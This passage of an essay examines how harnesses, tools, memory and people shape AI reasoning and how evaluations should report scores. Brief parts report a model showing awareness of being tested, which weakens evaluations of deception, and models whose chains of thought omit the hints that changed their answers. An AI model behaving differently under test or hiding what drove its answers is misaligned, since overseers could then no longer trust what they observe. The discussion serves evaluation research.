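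Jung and Son conclude that the harness provides most of the ability and the language model plays only a small role. This follows partly from the order in which they built the system, because they gave the harness every job it could do and then measured what a small model added. Since gpt-5-mini won 77.8% of games by itself, a capable model can evidently do all of these jobs without the harness. Jung and Son didn't test gpt-5-mini inside the harness, so we don't know how well the two would work together. Battleship also suits a planning program unusually well, because its rules are simple and the program can calculate probabilities.

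In most harnesses, planning means adding text to the prompt. A written plan might help because of its content or only because it makes the prompt longer. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested this in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, using simulated customer service for a shop. Some runs included a plan written in advance for the task, while others included the same number of words from the shop's policies in random order. The plans raised the success rate by 7.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.2 to 13.4. The shuffled text made little difference compared with no added text, so the benefit seems to have come from the plans' content.

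The plans helped more on complex tasks, and they helped some models much more than others. Kimi's success rate barely changed, although it started at a similar level to those of models that gained more. Perhaps Kimi could already make such plans itself, or perhaps it didn't follow the ones it received.

Zhang, Xu and Chen also tested a check at the end of each run. The same model read at most the last eight messages, without access to the shop's database, and decided whether to accept the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). About two in five of the results it accepted were still wrong. The check made the accepted results more reliable, but it didn't improve the agent's work or reverse mistakes it had already made, such as refunding the wrong order.

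### When the model writes its own solver

A tool can change what a model has to do. A model that writes and runs a program no longer does the calculation itself, but it has to get the program right. A higher score with tools therefore doesn't show that the model has become better at the task without them.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game, including programs to read the board, predict the effects of moves and search for a route. For tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find a route, then another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. A further program compared these predictions with what happened in the game.

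Suppose such a maze has 400 squares and the patrols repeat their route every 12 turns. The player's situation depends on the square and the point in the cycle, so there are 400 × 12 = 4,800 possible situations. A breadth-first search can go through all of them in a fraction of a second. Writing them out in a chain of thought would take tens of thousands of tokens, and one mistake could make the answer wrong.

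The program can search the maze only after Astra has worked out the rules by watching the game. If Astra wrongly assumes that the guards move before the player, the search will return a route that is perfect under the wrong rules. Comparing the predictions with the game can reveal this mistake. The program does the calculation, using rules and a method that come from the model. In the Battleship harness, by contrast, Jung and Son had written the planning program before the game began.

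Astra played well without writing code, scoring 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, where it planned in text. In its notes it used a compact notation of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a series of changes to coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize gives no score for the PRO-LONG runs, so we can't tell from them how much the solvers added. ARC Prize does attribute those results to the model and its tools together, and says that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

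Code may matter more for weaker models. ARC Prize (2026) awarded first place in a competition for open systems to "The Duck", which uses a small open model and treats each game as a programming problem. But having tools isn't enough to score well. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a version of OpenClaw with memory and code execution scored 5.2% on the public games in May 2026. Leaderboard entries can use different models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the tools.

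Models may also write code when a task calls for a different tool. About a third of the public tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* name graphical software as the main tool. Sun and colleagues found that agents often wrote scripts instead of using this software, and suggest that the agents lacked the specialised knowledge to use it.

### Finding the right page

Stored notes are useful only if the model can find the one it needs. Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, treats a model's input as a single page and asks how many pages it has to read to find one fact. If N pages are in random order, the average is

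(N + 1) / 2

With an index that divides the material into b parts at each level, the number is at most

⌈log_b N⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a million pages and b = 100, this is about 500,000 reads without the index and at most four with it. The difference grows during a long task. If a model adds one page at every step and has to look something up each time, 1,000 steps take about 250,000 reads without an index and fewer than 3,000 with one.

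Mainen had GPT-4o-mini look up random codes, with ten entries to a page. With 500 entries, it typically read 21 pages when the order was random but only one when it had an index. When he scrambled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy fell from 94% to 58%. The drop is good evidence that the model was using the index and not just benefiting from a different prompt.

A stronger model can make up for some of the missing organisation. When the pages were in order but had no index, GPT-4o-mini still read 21 pages. GPT-5.4 read only five, because it kept opening the page in the middle of the remaining range and discarding the half that couldn't contain the entry. It had learned a search method that the weaker model couldn't carry out reliably. The index still saved GPT-5.4 four reads, a much smaller advantage than the index had over pages in random order.

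Mainen argues, citing Clark and Chalmers, that a model with an indexed store is a different cognitive system, partly made up of its external memory. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it is about how many pages the model has to read. Adams and Aizawa could accept every number and still say that the index only helps the model to reason. But the amount of reading can determine what the system is able to do. With 2,000 entries, a lookup took GPT-4o-mini about 914,000 tokens without an index and 6,000 with one, so a task with a limited token budget may be feasible only with the index.

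External memory can also fail because the model seems to know the answer already. Mainen repeated the test with encyclopedia entries on subjects that GPT-4o-mini had almost certainly met in training. With 200 entries and a two-level index, accuracy was only 27%. In most trials the model never opened a page and used up its token budget generating plausible answers from memory. Mainen blames the familiar content, because the same kind of index worked perfectly for numbered lists. But the index mattered too, since the model got 100% of the encyclopedia questions right with a one-level index to 200 entries. With 500 entries and a one-level index, it read a median of 3.5 pages instead of one, but its accuracy was still 90%, compared with 43% for the two-level index. Familiar content seems to have caused much more trouble when finding the page took an extra step. Mainen recommends using language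 models to build an index, where their understanding of the content helps, and an ordinary program to look things up in it.

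## Do the people and institutions around the model take part in the reasoning?

People build the harness and its tools. They also write the text that models learn from, choose the problems and decide which results to believe. Some of them supply steps in the reasoning, while others provide a condition for it or judge it afterwards. For 17 × 24, their contributions might look like this:

- Textbook authors explained how to split 24 into 20 and 4, and the model learned from their text. This is a condition, because the authors made the calculation possible but never saw the question.
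- A user chose the question. This is usually a condition too, but a question can contain part of its own solution. A user who asks for 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4 has already done the split.
- Engineers wrote the program that scored the model's attempts in training. Their work is another condition, since it shaped the weights before anyone asked the question.
- A user generates five answers and keeps one. This is a judgement afterwards. It determines which answer other people see, but not how the model reached it.
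- A colleague checks the answer. If the model has finished for good, this is also a judgement afterwards. If the model will revise whatever she rejects, her check is part of the process, even when she finds nothing wrong.

### A crew that computes a position

The best-known argument for counting everyone involved comes from a study of navigation. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out its position near land:

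1. Sailors on each side of the ship sight landmarks through a telescopic instrument and read off the direction of each one.
2. They report the directions by telephone to a recorder, who writes them in a log.
3. A plotter draws a line on the chart through each landmark, in the reported direction. The ship must be somewhere on every line, so its position is where the lines cross.
4. The crew starts again a few minutes later.

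Sailors take the bearings, and a separate person, the plotter, uses them to work out the ship's position. Hutchins calls the whole cycle a computation, in which information changes form as it passes between people and instruments. The chart contributes too, because surveyors already did much of the work when they measured the coast.

During the study, the ship's gyrocompass failed, and the crew had to correct each direction by hand, which took several additions. After dozens of corrections, they were dividing the additions among themselves efficiently, though according to Hutchins nobody had planned this. A group can therefore have a method that none of its members thought of, and someone who studied the members one at a time would miss it. But this doesn't prove that the crew as a whole was thinking. Adams and Aizawa, who objected to the idea of the extended mind, could say that several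 people were each thinking and exchanging numbers.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, so that people could convince others and evaluate what others told them. This would explain why people are often lazy and biased when they defend their own opinions but more demanding when they assess someone else's.

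Some of their evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the player has to say which cards to turn over to test it. The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4 or only E. In a 1998 study by Moshman and Geil, 9% of people working alone solved the puzzle, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

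If each group had adopted the answer of any member who could solve the puzzle alone, at most about 43% of the groups should have succeeded. More than that did, so the discussion itself seems to have produced some of the solutions. But Mercier and Sperber's theory is about what human reasoning evolved to do, and a model doesn't share that evolutionary history. For reasoning models, the more useful question is whether outside criticism changes the result.

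### Hundreds of proofs from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing power on average.

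People seem to have done very little between the question and the proof. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports. But OpenAI hasn't published the prompts, and a prompt can contain a hint, as when Huang and Yang suggested that their system try induction. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat claims about single agents as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

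People contributed much more before and after the model ran. Mathematicians had worked on some of the problems for decades, and OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. This selection makes the model's success rate hard to estimate. If each family answered one problem, 372 families would be about 9% of 4,000, but OpenAI may have left out correct results it considered unimportant. Selecting a proof doesn't add a step to it, but it can make the model look more reliable than it is if readers don't know how many problems it failed to solve.

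Some of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, in which a small program checks that every step follows from definitions and axioms by fixed rules. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files for ten results OpenAI had released in August contained no such gaps. A proof that has no gaps and passes the check leaves very little doubt that the formal statement follows from the axioms. An author can also fill a gap without "sorry" by adding an extra axiom, so readers should check for those too.

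The program can't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Someone who overlooks this when translating a conjecture could produce an easier statement, and a correct proof of that statement would leave the conjecture open. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* lists this translation as something experts still have to assess, along with whether a result is new and relevant and who deserves credit for it.

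The day after the October release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). That left 719 manuscripts, and about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. The changes affected 2.4% of the original manuscripts, but specialists had only had a day to read them, so this figure isn't an error rate. Engadget reported that a panel of mathematicians advising OpenAI had confirmed the results, but International Business Times reported that the panel hadn't endorsed them and that experts usually take months or years to accept major results.

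Someone who finds and repairs a sign error in a proof takes part in the reasoning of the corrected version, but someone who only approves the finished proof does not. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers the August results, makes a similar distinction. It says that OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and take responsibility for their correctness, but that the model generated the mathematical arguments. Like approval, taking responsibility doesn't add a step to a proof, though it matters to readers, who need someone to answer for mistakes.

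### Who found the enzyme?

People can also contribute to a result without knowing it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude models had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene sits next to a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA sequences. This layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic calls the system ART and doesn't yet know what it does.

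*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which Anthropic's scientists gave AI agents one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents then worked without human input for 21.5 hours, in 949 sessions. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye" in the raw DNA, then counted the repeats and compared them with known systems. Human scientists carried out the laboratory tests.

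By this account, people set the goal and judged the reports, and the agents did everything in between. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questions whether the agents did it independently. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he has studied the enzymes since he came across them in 2022. His group hadn't published its findings, but it had shared key results with Claude, including a draft manuscript. It had also analysed the same viral RNA data that the agents later retrieved.

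Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them. Mestre acknowledges that he can't be sure and that the overlap could be a coincidence.

Mestre may well have found the system first, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in California, says that many people in the field knew about it. The agents could still have reasoned their way to it. If nothing from the Copenhagen group reached the model, the agents worked out something that other people already knew. If the group's drafts did reach the model, the group would deserve much of the credit for the idea, and the agents may have been partly repeating it, like Block's conversation machine.

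In the Anthropic preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that the agents noticed the repeats on their own. As evidence, they cite the session transcripts and signals inside the network that respond to repeated DNA. The signals suggest that the network can detect repeats, but they don't show why an agent considered these particular repeats worth pursuing. A model that had learned about such systems from a draft might have produced a very similar transcript.

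A better test would repeat the search with a model trained before the group shared its drafts, if a model that old were capable enough. Anthropic could also add invented repeat systems to the database and count how many the agents report, since no draft could have described them.

The researchers who recorded the viral RNA in 2022 also contributed by supplying measurements for someone else to use, as the sailors who took bearings did. But the sailors worked on a shared problem with the plotter and could take another bearing if a line looked wrong. The 2022 researchers had finished their experiment years before the agents used the data. Anthropic's laboratory scientists are more like the sailors, because they can run new tests as the agents propose explanations of what ART does.

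### Good engineering, rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people set a research question and judge the result but leave nearly everything else to agents. They worked with researchers who had written two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model that works on tables of data meets an unfamiliar kind of data. These researchers wrote their research questions without suggesting an approach. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 in API credits and access to GPUs for each question.

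The original authors graded the agents' two papers as if they were conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to patch a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for clearer writing.

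The agents' main weakness was judging what to do next. In the persona study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could provide little evidence for or against them. Both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.

The authors' verdicts came too late to contribute to the research, but AI reviewers had given the agents similar criticism earlier. In the persona study, for example, both the human expert and the agent's reviewer objected that the personality traits were hand-picked. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats rather than redesigning the research. Kirgis and colleagues think this was partly because the AI reviews listed serious problems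 alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight.

Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict that reviewers find faults the writer missed, but here the exchange of arguments did little to improve the research. The AI reviewers may also be worse at judging papers than they seem, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have been right about these two.

If a human supervisor said on the first day that a dataset was too small, and the agent replaced it, the supervisor would have supplied a step in the research. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this kind of help. They could test it by giving some agents a single comment from the original authors after ten hours, naming the most serious problem, and comparing those agents' finished papers with the others. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic expects that guidance from experts would improve Claude's results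 in that field, but it hasn't measured the effect.

The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, nearly all of the same failures appeared, so they probably weren't specific to one model or harness.

### What a wide boundary can't explain

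Suppose two models learn from the same textbooks, work on the same problem and submit their proofs to the same referees, but only one proof is correct. What the models shared can't explain the difference. For example, Sun and colleagues ran twelve models in one harness and got very different success rates on the same tasks. Someone who credits the reasoning to the whole institution would have to describe the best and worst of these models in the same way.

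A defender of the wide view can use the same argument in reverse. If a model succeeds with an expert's guidance and fails without it, the model can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases. Something can also be essential even if it stays constant. But the same is true of a data centre's power supply, so this reply shows that institutions can matter a great deal, not that they take part in the reasoning.

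Hutchins's own method is a better defence of the wide view. He follows each number from the instrument to the chart instead of treating the crew as a single thinker, so he can ask whether a wrong position came from a sailor who misread a direction or a plotter who drew the wrong line. An account of a whole institution can therefore explain individual successes and failures, provided it keeps track of who did what.

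The individual contributions then explain most of the result, and treating them all as one system adds little. It adds more when people adjust to one another as they work, as the crew did after the gyrocompass failed. If OpenAI's account of its single prompts is right, there was no such adjustment while the model was writing most of its proofs.

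## What should an evaluation test, and what should it report?

An evaluation always tests a particular combination of model, harness, budget and people, even if the published score carries only the model's name. Evaluators should choose the combination to suit their question:

| Question | What to test |
|---|---|
| Which model is better? | Each model in the same plain harness, with the same budget |
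| How well will this product work? | The product's own harness, settings and budget |
| What is the most a determined person could get out of this model? | The best available harness and tools, with many attempts |
| How does the system reason? | One part changed at a time, with the rest held fixed |

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 was largely about which of these questions to ask. ARC Prize designed its Standard harness to compare models from different companies. OpenAI says this wasn't the first time a generic harness had produced a surprisingly low score by discarding a model's reasoning, and it recommends relying on tests that use the settings in its own products. That is good advice for someone choosing a product, but a comparison in which every company uses its own harness can't show which model is better.

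Evaluators testing a product also have to decide what counts as success. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) mentions a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but solved the customer's problem. The airline and the customer might well disagree about whether that should count as a success.

Estimating the most a model could do matters mainly for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that such tests have to examine models at the upper limit of their abilities, and lists careful prompts and external tools among the ways to get there. A failed attempt shows only that the testers didn't succeed with their set-up, and someone with a better harness or more money might succeed.

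The size of the budget has become more important. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI says that many earlier models levelled off quickly on cyber tasks, so extra budget mostly added cost. Since November 2025, it has found models that can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. From a minute to an hour, token use therefore rises about a thousandfold while the time rises sixtyfold. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and the score can make them look too hard for the model. On a medical benchmark, however, every model levelled off within the standard budget. Extra tokens help most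 when agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

To study how a system reasons, researchers have to change its parts separately. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, did this with agents that had to find and operate specialist scientific models, such as one that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images. They varied the information the agent received, its reasoning, its instructions to check its answer, its time limit and the language model. Instructing agents to check their answers raised the share of runs in which they checked against reference data only from 19% to 22%. Giving them a tool that scored their answers roughly tripled that share. If the researchers had tested only the instructions, they might have concluded that these agents couldn't be led to check their work.

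The effect of one part also depended on the others. With more time, the small and medium language models finished more often but had lower average scores, while the large one improved on both. A test that changes one part at a time therefore shows that part's effect only in the system tested.

### Scores that answer a different question

People often attribute a system's score to the model alone. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports in its opening summary that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but doesn't name the harness there. Astra achieved that score with OpenAI's memory features, so the news reports that compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the Standard harness weren't comparing the models alone.

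The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model is weak when the harness is at fault. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran a model with about two billion weights in four harnesses, on tasks that required it to produce files. It scored 0.821 out of 1 in Mingbird, their own harness, and 0.271 in the best of the other three. In those three, 53 of its 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although they had at least an hour and a half, so the scores there are little evidence of whether the model could have done the tasks.

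Wang and Huang had an interest in making Mingbird look good, and comparing whole harnesses can't show which feature made the difference. They also ran a narrower test on 18 new tasks, turning off five of the six checks Mingbird makes before accepting a task as finished. This lowered the score by 0.152, so the checks probably explain only part of the larger gap.

A harness can even make a system worse than the model inside it. In one task, Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents 152 multiple-choice questions on astronomy. The language model scored 96.7% by itself, and a specialist astronomy model scored 67.1%. Using the specialist was optional, but the agents used it in 99.8% of runs and averaged only 68.5%. That score alone would badly underestimate how well the language model can answer astronomy questions, but it does reflect the agents' poor choice of which model to rely on, which matters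 to anyone who wants to use them for research.

Comparing one system's single attempt with another's best of many is a simpler mistake, but it can be just as misleading. The research organisation METR measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, judged by how long a human expert would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If half of its attempts at the mixed tasks succeed, it scores 50% with one attempt per task and about 66% with the best of six. A company with an identical system could compare its own best-of-six score with a competitor's single-attempt score and claim a 16-point lead.

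A score can also reflect answers that the system remembered or looked up. If a benchmark's problems and solutions are online, the model may have seen them in training, or the harness may find them with a web search. In its testing policy, ARC Prize says it keeps the tasks for its main leaderboard unpublished and requires companies not to retain them. It calls these tasks "semi-private" because it has to send them to the companies' servers, where some could leak. It also leaves web search off so the model can't reveal the tasks to the web.

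Secrecy helps only with new problems. For problems already public, evaluators can change a detail so that the original answer becomes wrong, as Jin and colleagues did when they edited a link in each logic puzzle. A system that still gives the original answer was probably not working from the question it was given.

### What to report

Readers can tell which question a score answers only if they know how the evaluators produced it. The table lists what they need and fills it in for Astra's 99.9%, using ARC Prize's results and testing policy:

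| Item | What to report | Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version | GPT-6 Astra, with no date or version number in the results |
| Reasoning effort | The setting used, and scores at other settings | High; ARC Prize also gives scores for the other five levels |
| Token and money budget | The limits set in advance and the amount used | $18,817 spent; token limits are in a separate configuration file |
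| Number of attempts | Runs per task, including attempts inside the harness | One run |
| Selection rule | How the evaluators or the system chose the result | The highest score among six effort levels |
| Tools | Everything the model could use | The game's own controls; code and web search are off by default |
| Memory policy | What the harness kept, summarised or deleted | It kept private reasoning and summarised long conversations |
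| Human help | Hints, corrections and restarts | None mentioned |
| Ablations | What happened when one part was removed or changed | Effort varied and the whole harness swapped; the two memory features not tested separately |

This is better than most published results, but the reported scores are the best of six effort levels. With the adapter, Astra averaged 98.3% across the levels and its best score was 99.9%, so picking the best made little difference. With the Standard harness, the average was 44.7% and the best was 62.7%. The 62.7% came at maximum effort, which a tester could reasonably have chosen in advance, but the 99.9% came at the third-highest level, which a tester would have had no obvious reason to choose before seeing the results.

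The budget is also unclear. Under ARC Prize's policy, no run on the semi-private tasks can cost more than $10,000, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems that cost less than this limit. But all twelve Astra runs cost more, from about $17,300 to $49,800. ARC Prize may have made an exception or may not have updated its policy, but readers need to know which limit applied.

Reporting how many tokens each system used isn't enough to show that a comparison was fair, because two systems might both use a million tokens when one had finished its task and the other had reached its token limit. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of research on tools and skills for agents, points out that to claim budgets were exactly equal, an evaluation must set a common limit in advance, with rules for how each system may use it.

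Evaluators should report the reasoning effort because more isn't always better. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that higher effort didn't improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Evaluators should also repeat the test where they can. Wiedmann and colleagues ran every configuration five times, and about 54% of the variation in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration, even after they excluded runs with no real attempt. ARC Prize uses a single run. That probably matters little for Astra's near-perfect scores with the adapter, but small differences between other systems could be due to chance.

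### What evaluators disclose now

ARC Prize labels each ARC-AGI-3 score with its harness and publishes its testing code and recordings of the games. It can't publish Astra's private reasoning, because the adapter stores it in a form that ARC Prize can't read.

METR chooses a harness for each model on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. It checks the runs for cheating and for whether the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR also discloses limits on its independence. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max says that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

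METR's two usual harnesses show why attempts inside the harness belong in the list. ReAct is a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. In Triframe, the model gets advice from another copy of itself. Several copies then propose actions, others rate the proposals, and the harness carries out only the highest-rated one. A single Triframe run therefore contains a small search at every step.

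METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the general harnesses ReAct and Triframe held models back. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex. Across many resamplings of the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, close to the 50% expected if there were no difference, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

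This is evidence that a harness built for a particular model doesn't always help. But Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check in while the agent works, and nobody did that in METR's tests. GPT-5 sometimes ended its runs in Codex by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. So the finding may not hold for ordinary use of these products.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) want disclosure to be compulsory. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a "Harness Card" to accompany every agent benchmark score. The card covers the computing environment, tools, context, scheduling, logs, verification and permissions. Its fields don't include reasoning effort or the number of scored attempts, so it would need additions to cover the list above.

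They support their case with an experiment in which three models each attempted 100 programming tasks in three harnesses. The table gives the percentage solved, averaged over two runs:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Each model came first in one of the harnesses. Zhang and colleagues found that the variance of the scores (the average squared distance from their mean) was, on average, 7.8 times as large across harnesses as across models. They present this as evidence that the harness often matters more than the choice among similar models.

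The design explains much of that ratio. The models chosen had nearly identical scores on a coding leaderboard, so they could hardly differ much. The minimal harness was also deliberately poor, with no retries when a tool failed. Without that harness, the ratio falls to about 3.3. Some changes in ranking are fragile too. For example, Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness is one extra success in 200 attempts. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the ratio, though, because even a five-point harness effect would be enough to mislead someone comparing models that are two points apart.

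### Models and systems in European law

Lawmakers also have to decide which unit to examine. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Article 3 defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of other systems. Under Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The downloadable weights of gpt-oss-120b are therefore a model, while ChatGPT is a system.

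Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them, give information to businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties don't apply to open models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", including evaluation, adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

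The duties that apply to a system depend mostly on what people use it for. A system that screens job applicants, for example, generally counts as high-risk. Its provider must manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and ensure an appropriate level of accuracy. Far fewer duties apply to a system that helps people plan holidays.

This division makes sense when training determines a model's abilities and a system only directs them to a particular use, but it makes less sense when an ability comes from combining the two. Suppose a company builds a harness that gives another developer's model a much better memory, a code interpreter and hundreds of parallel attempts. The combined system might be able to do things that the model's developer never saw in testing. But the harness adds nothing to the training compute, so it doesn't bring the model closer to the threshold. The company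 is the provider of a system, so the duty to evaluate systemic risk stays with the model's developer. If the system isn't meant for a high-risk use, the stricter rules for systems may not apply either.

The Act partly addresses the problem. Annex XIII lets the European Commission consider a model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to" when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. Article 55 also requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, which a regulator could interpret as requiring a strong harness. But the article doesn't specify a harness, a budget or a number of attempts, so two developers could both test "the model" and learn very different things about what people will be able to do with it.

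### Is separate testing worth the cost?

Testing every combination of parts quickly becomes too expensive. If each of the first eight items in the reporting list had three settings, there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. At the $18,817 that ARC Prize spent on Astra's best run, testing each combination once would cost about $123 million. Changing one item at a time would take 17 runs and cost about $320,000, but would miss interactions between the parts. Even studies that test combinations of only some parts are large. Wiedmann and colleagues needed 8,640 runs for their main experiment, and Zhang and colleagues collected 52,168 runs for *When Agents Fail*.

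The other practical objection is that people never use a model by itself. Someone who pays for a coding assistant wants to know whether it fixes bugs, not how many points its memory adds to the score. For that customer, testing the whole product is cheaper and more relevant than a crossed experiment.

But if a company replaces the model and keeps the harness, the old score no longer describes what the customer is using, and a test of the whole product can't show whether the new model will suit the old harness. Software developers also deal with the parts directly, since they often choose the model and the harness separately. And a company can't use a product's score to support a claim that its model is better, because the score doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

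Evaluators can avoid most of the cost by running separate tests only when they want to make such a claim. The smallest useful design runs two models in each of two harnesses, which is enough to show whether the better model helps equally in both. The three-by-three experiment on programming tasks cost about $216 in model fees. Longer tasks cost far more, so expecting a crossed test for every new model on a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3 would be unreasonable.

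Disclosing settings takes much less work than running ablations, because the evaluators already know which settings they used. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* similarly notes that researchers can complete most of its checklist from runs they have already done. The work involved is therefore a good reason to skip many ablations, but not to leave out the harness, the budget or the number of attempts.

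## Which part must be checked before the system can be trusted?

A user who can check an answer doesn't need to trust whatever produced it, whether that was a network, a calculator or a lucky guess. She can check that 17 × 24 is 408, for example, by dividing 408 by 24 and seeing whether she gets 17. Similarly, she can rely on a proof that passes a formal check, wherever it came from, as long as the formal statement matches the original problem.

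Most advice is harder to check. If a system tells a patient to stop taking a drug, he may not find out for years whether the advice was good, and he will never find out what would have happened if he had ignored it. He has to rely on evidence about the process behind the advice. So does anyone who lets an agent take actions that are hard to undo, because checking the result afterward is too late if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file.

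A good track record is evidence about the process, but it can't easily rule out rare failures. A system that fails on 0.3% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. If it handles 10,000 tasks a day, it will fail on about 30 of them.

The model may also behave differently in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's chain of thought expressed awareness of being in a test in 50.6% of samples. Partly for this reason, Apollo didn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The testers couldn't have found this reason to doubt their results in the answers alone.

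### Does the text admit the hint?

A chain of thought is most useful for this purpose if it reports the factors that produced the answer. Researchers call this property faithfulness, and they often measure it with hints. Anthropic researchers did so in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The test works as follows:

1. The testers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say A.
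2. They ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, they read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions relying on the hint.

Some answers would change even without the hint, because the model samples its text at random. Suppose that out of 100 questions with four options, the model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to each of the other two new options 5 times. Then about 5 of the 30 switches are probably due to chance, leaving about 25 due to the hint. If the text mentions the hint in 10 cases, the corrected rate is 10 out of 25, or 40%.

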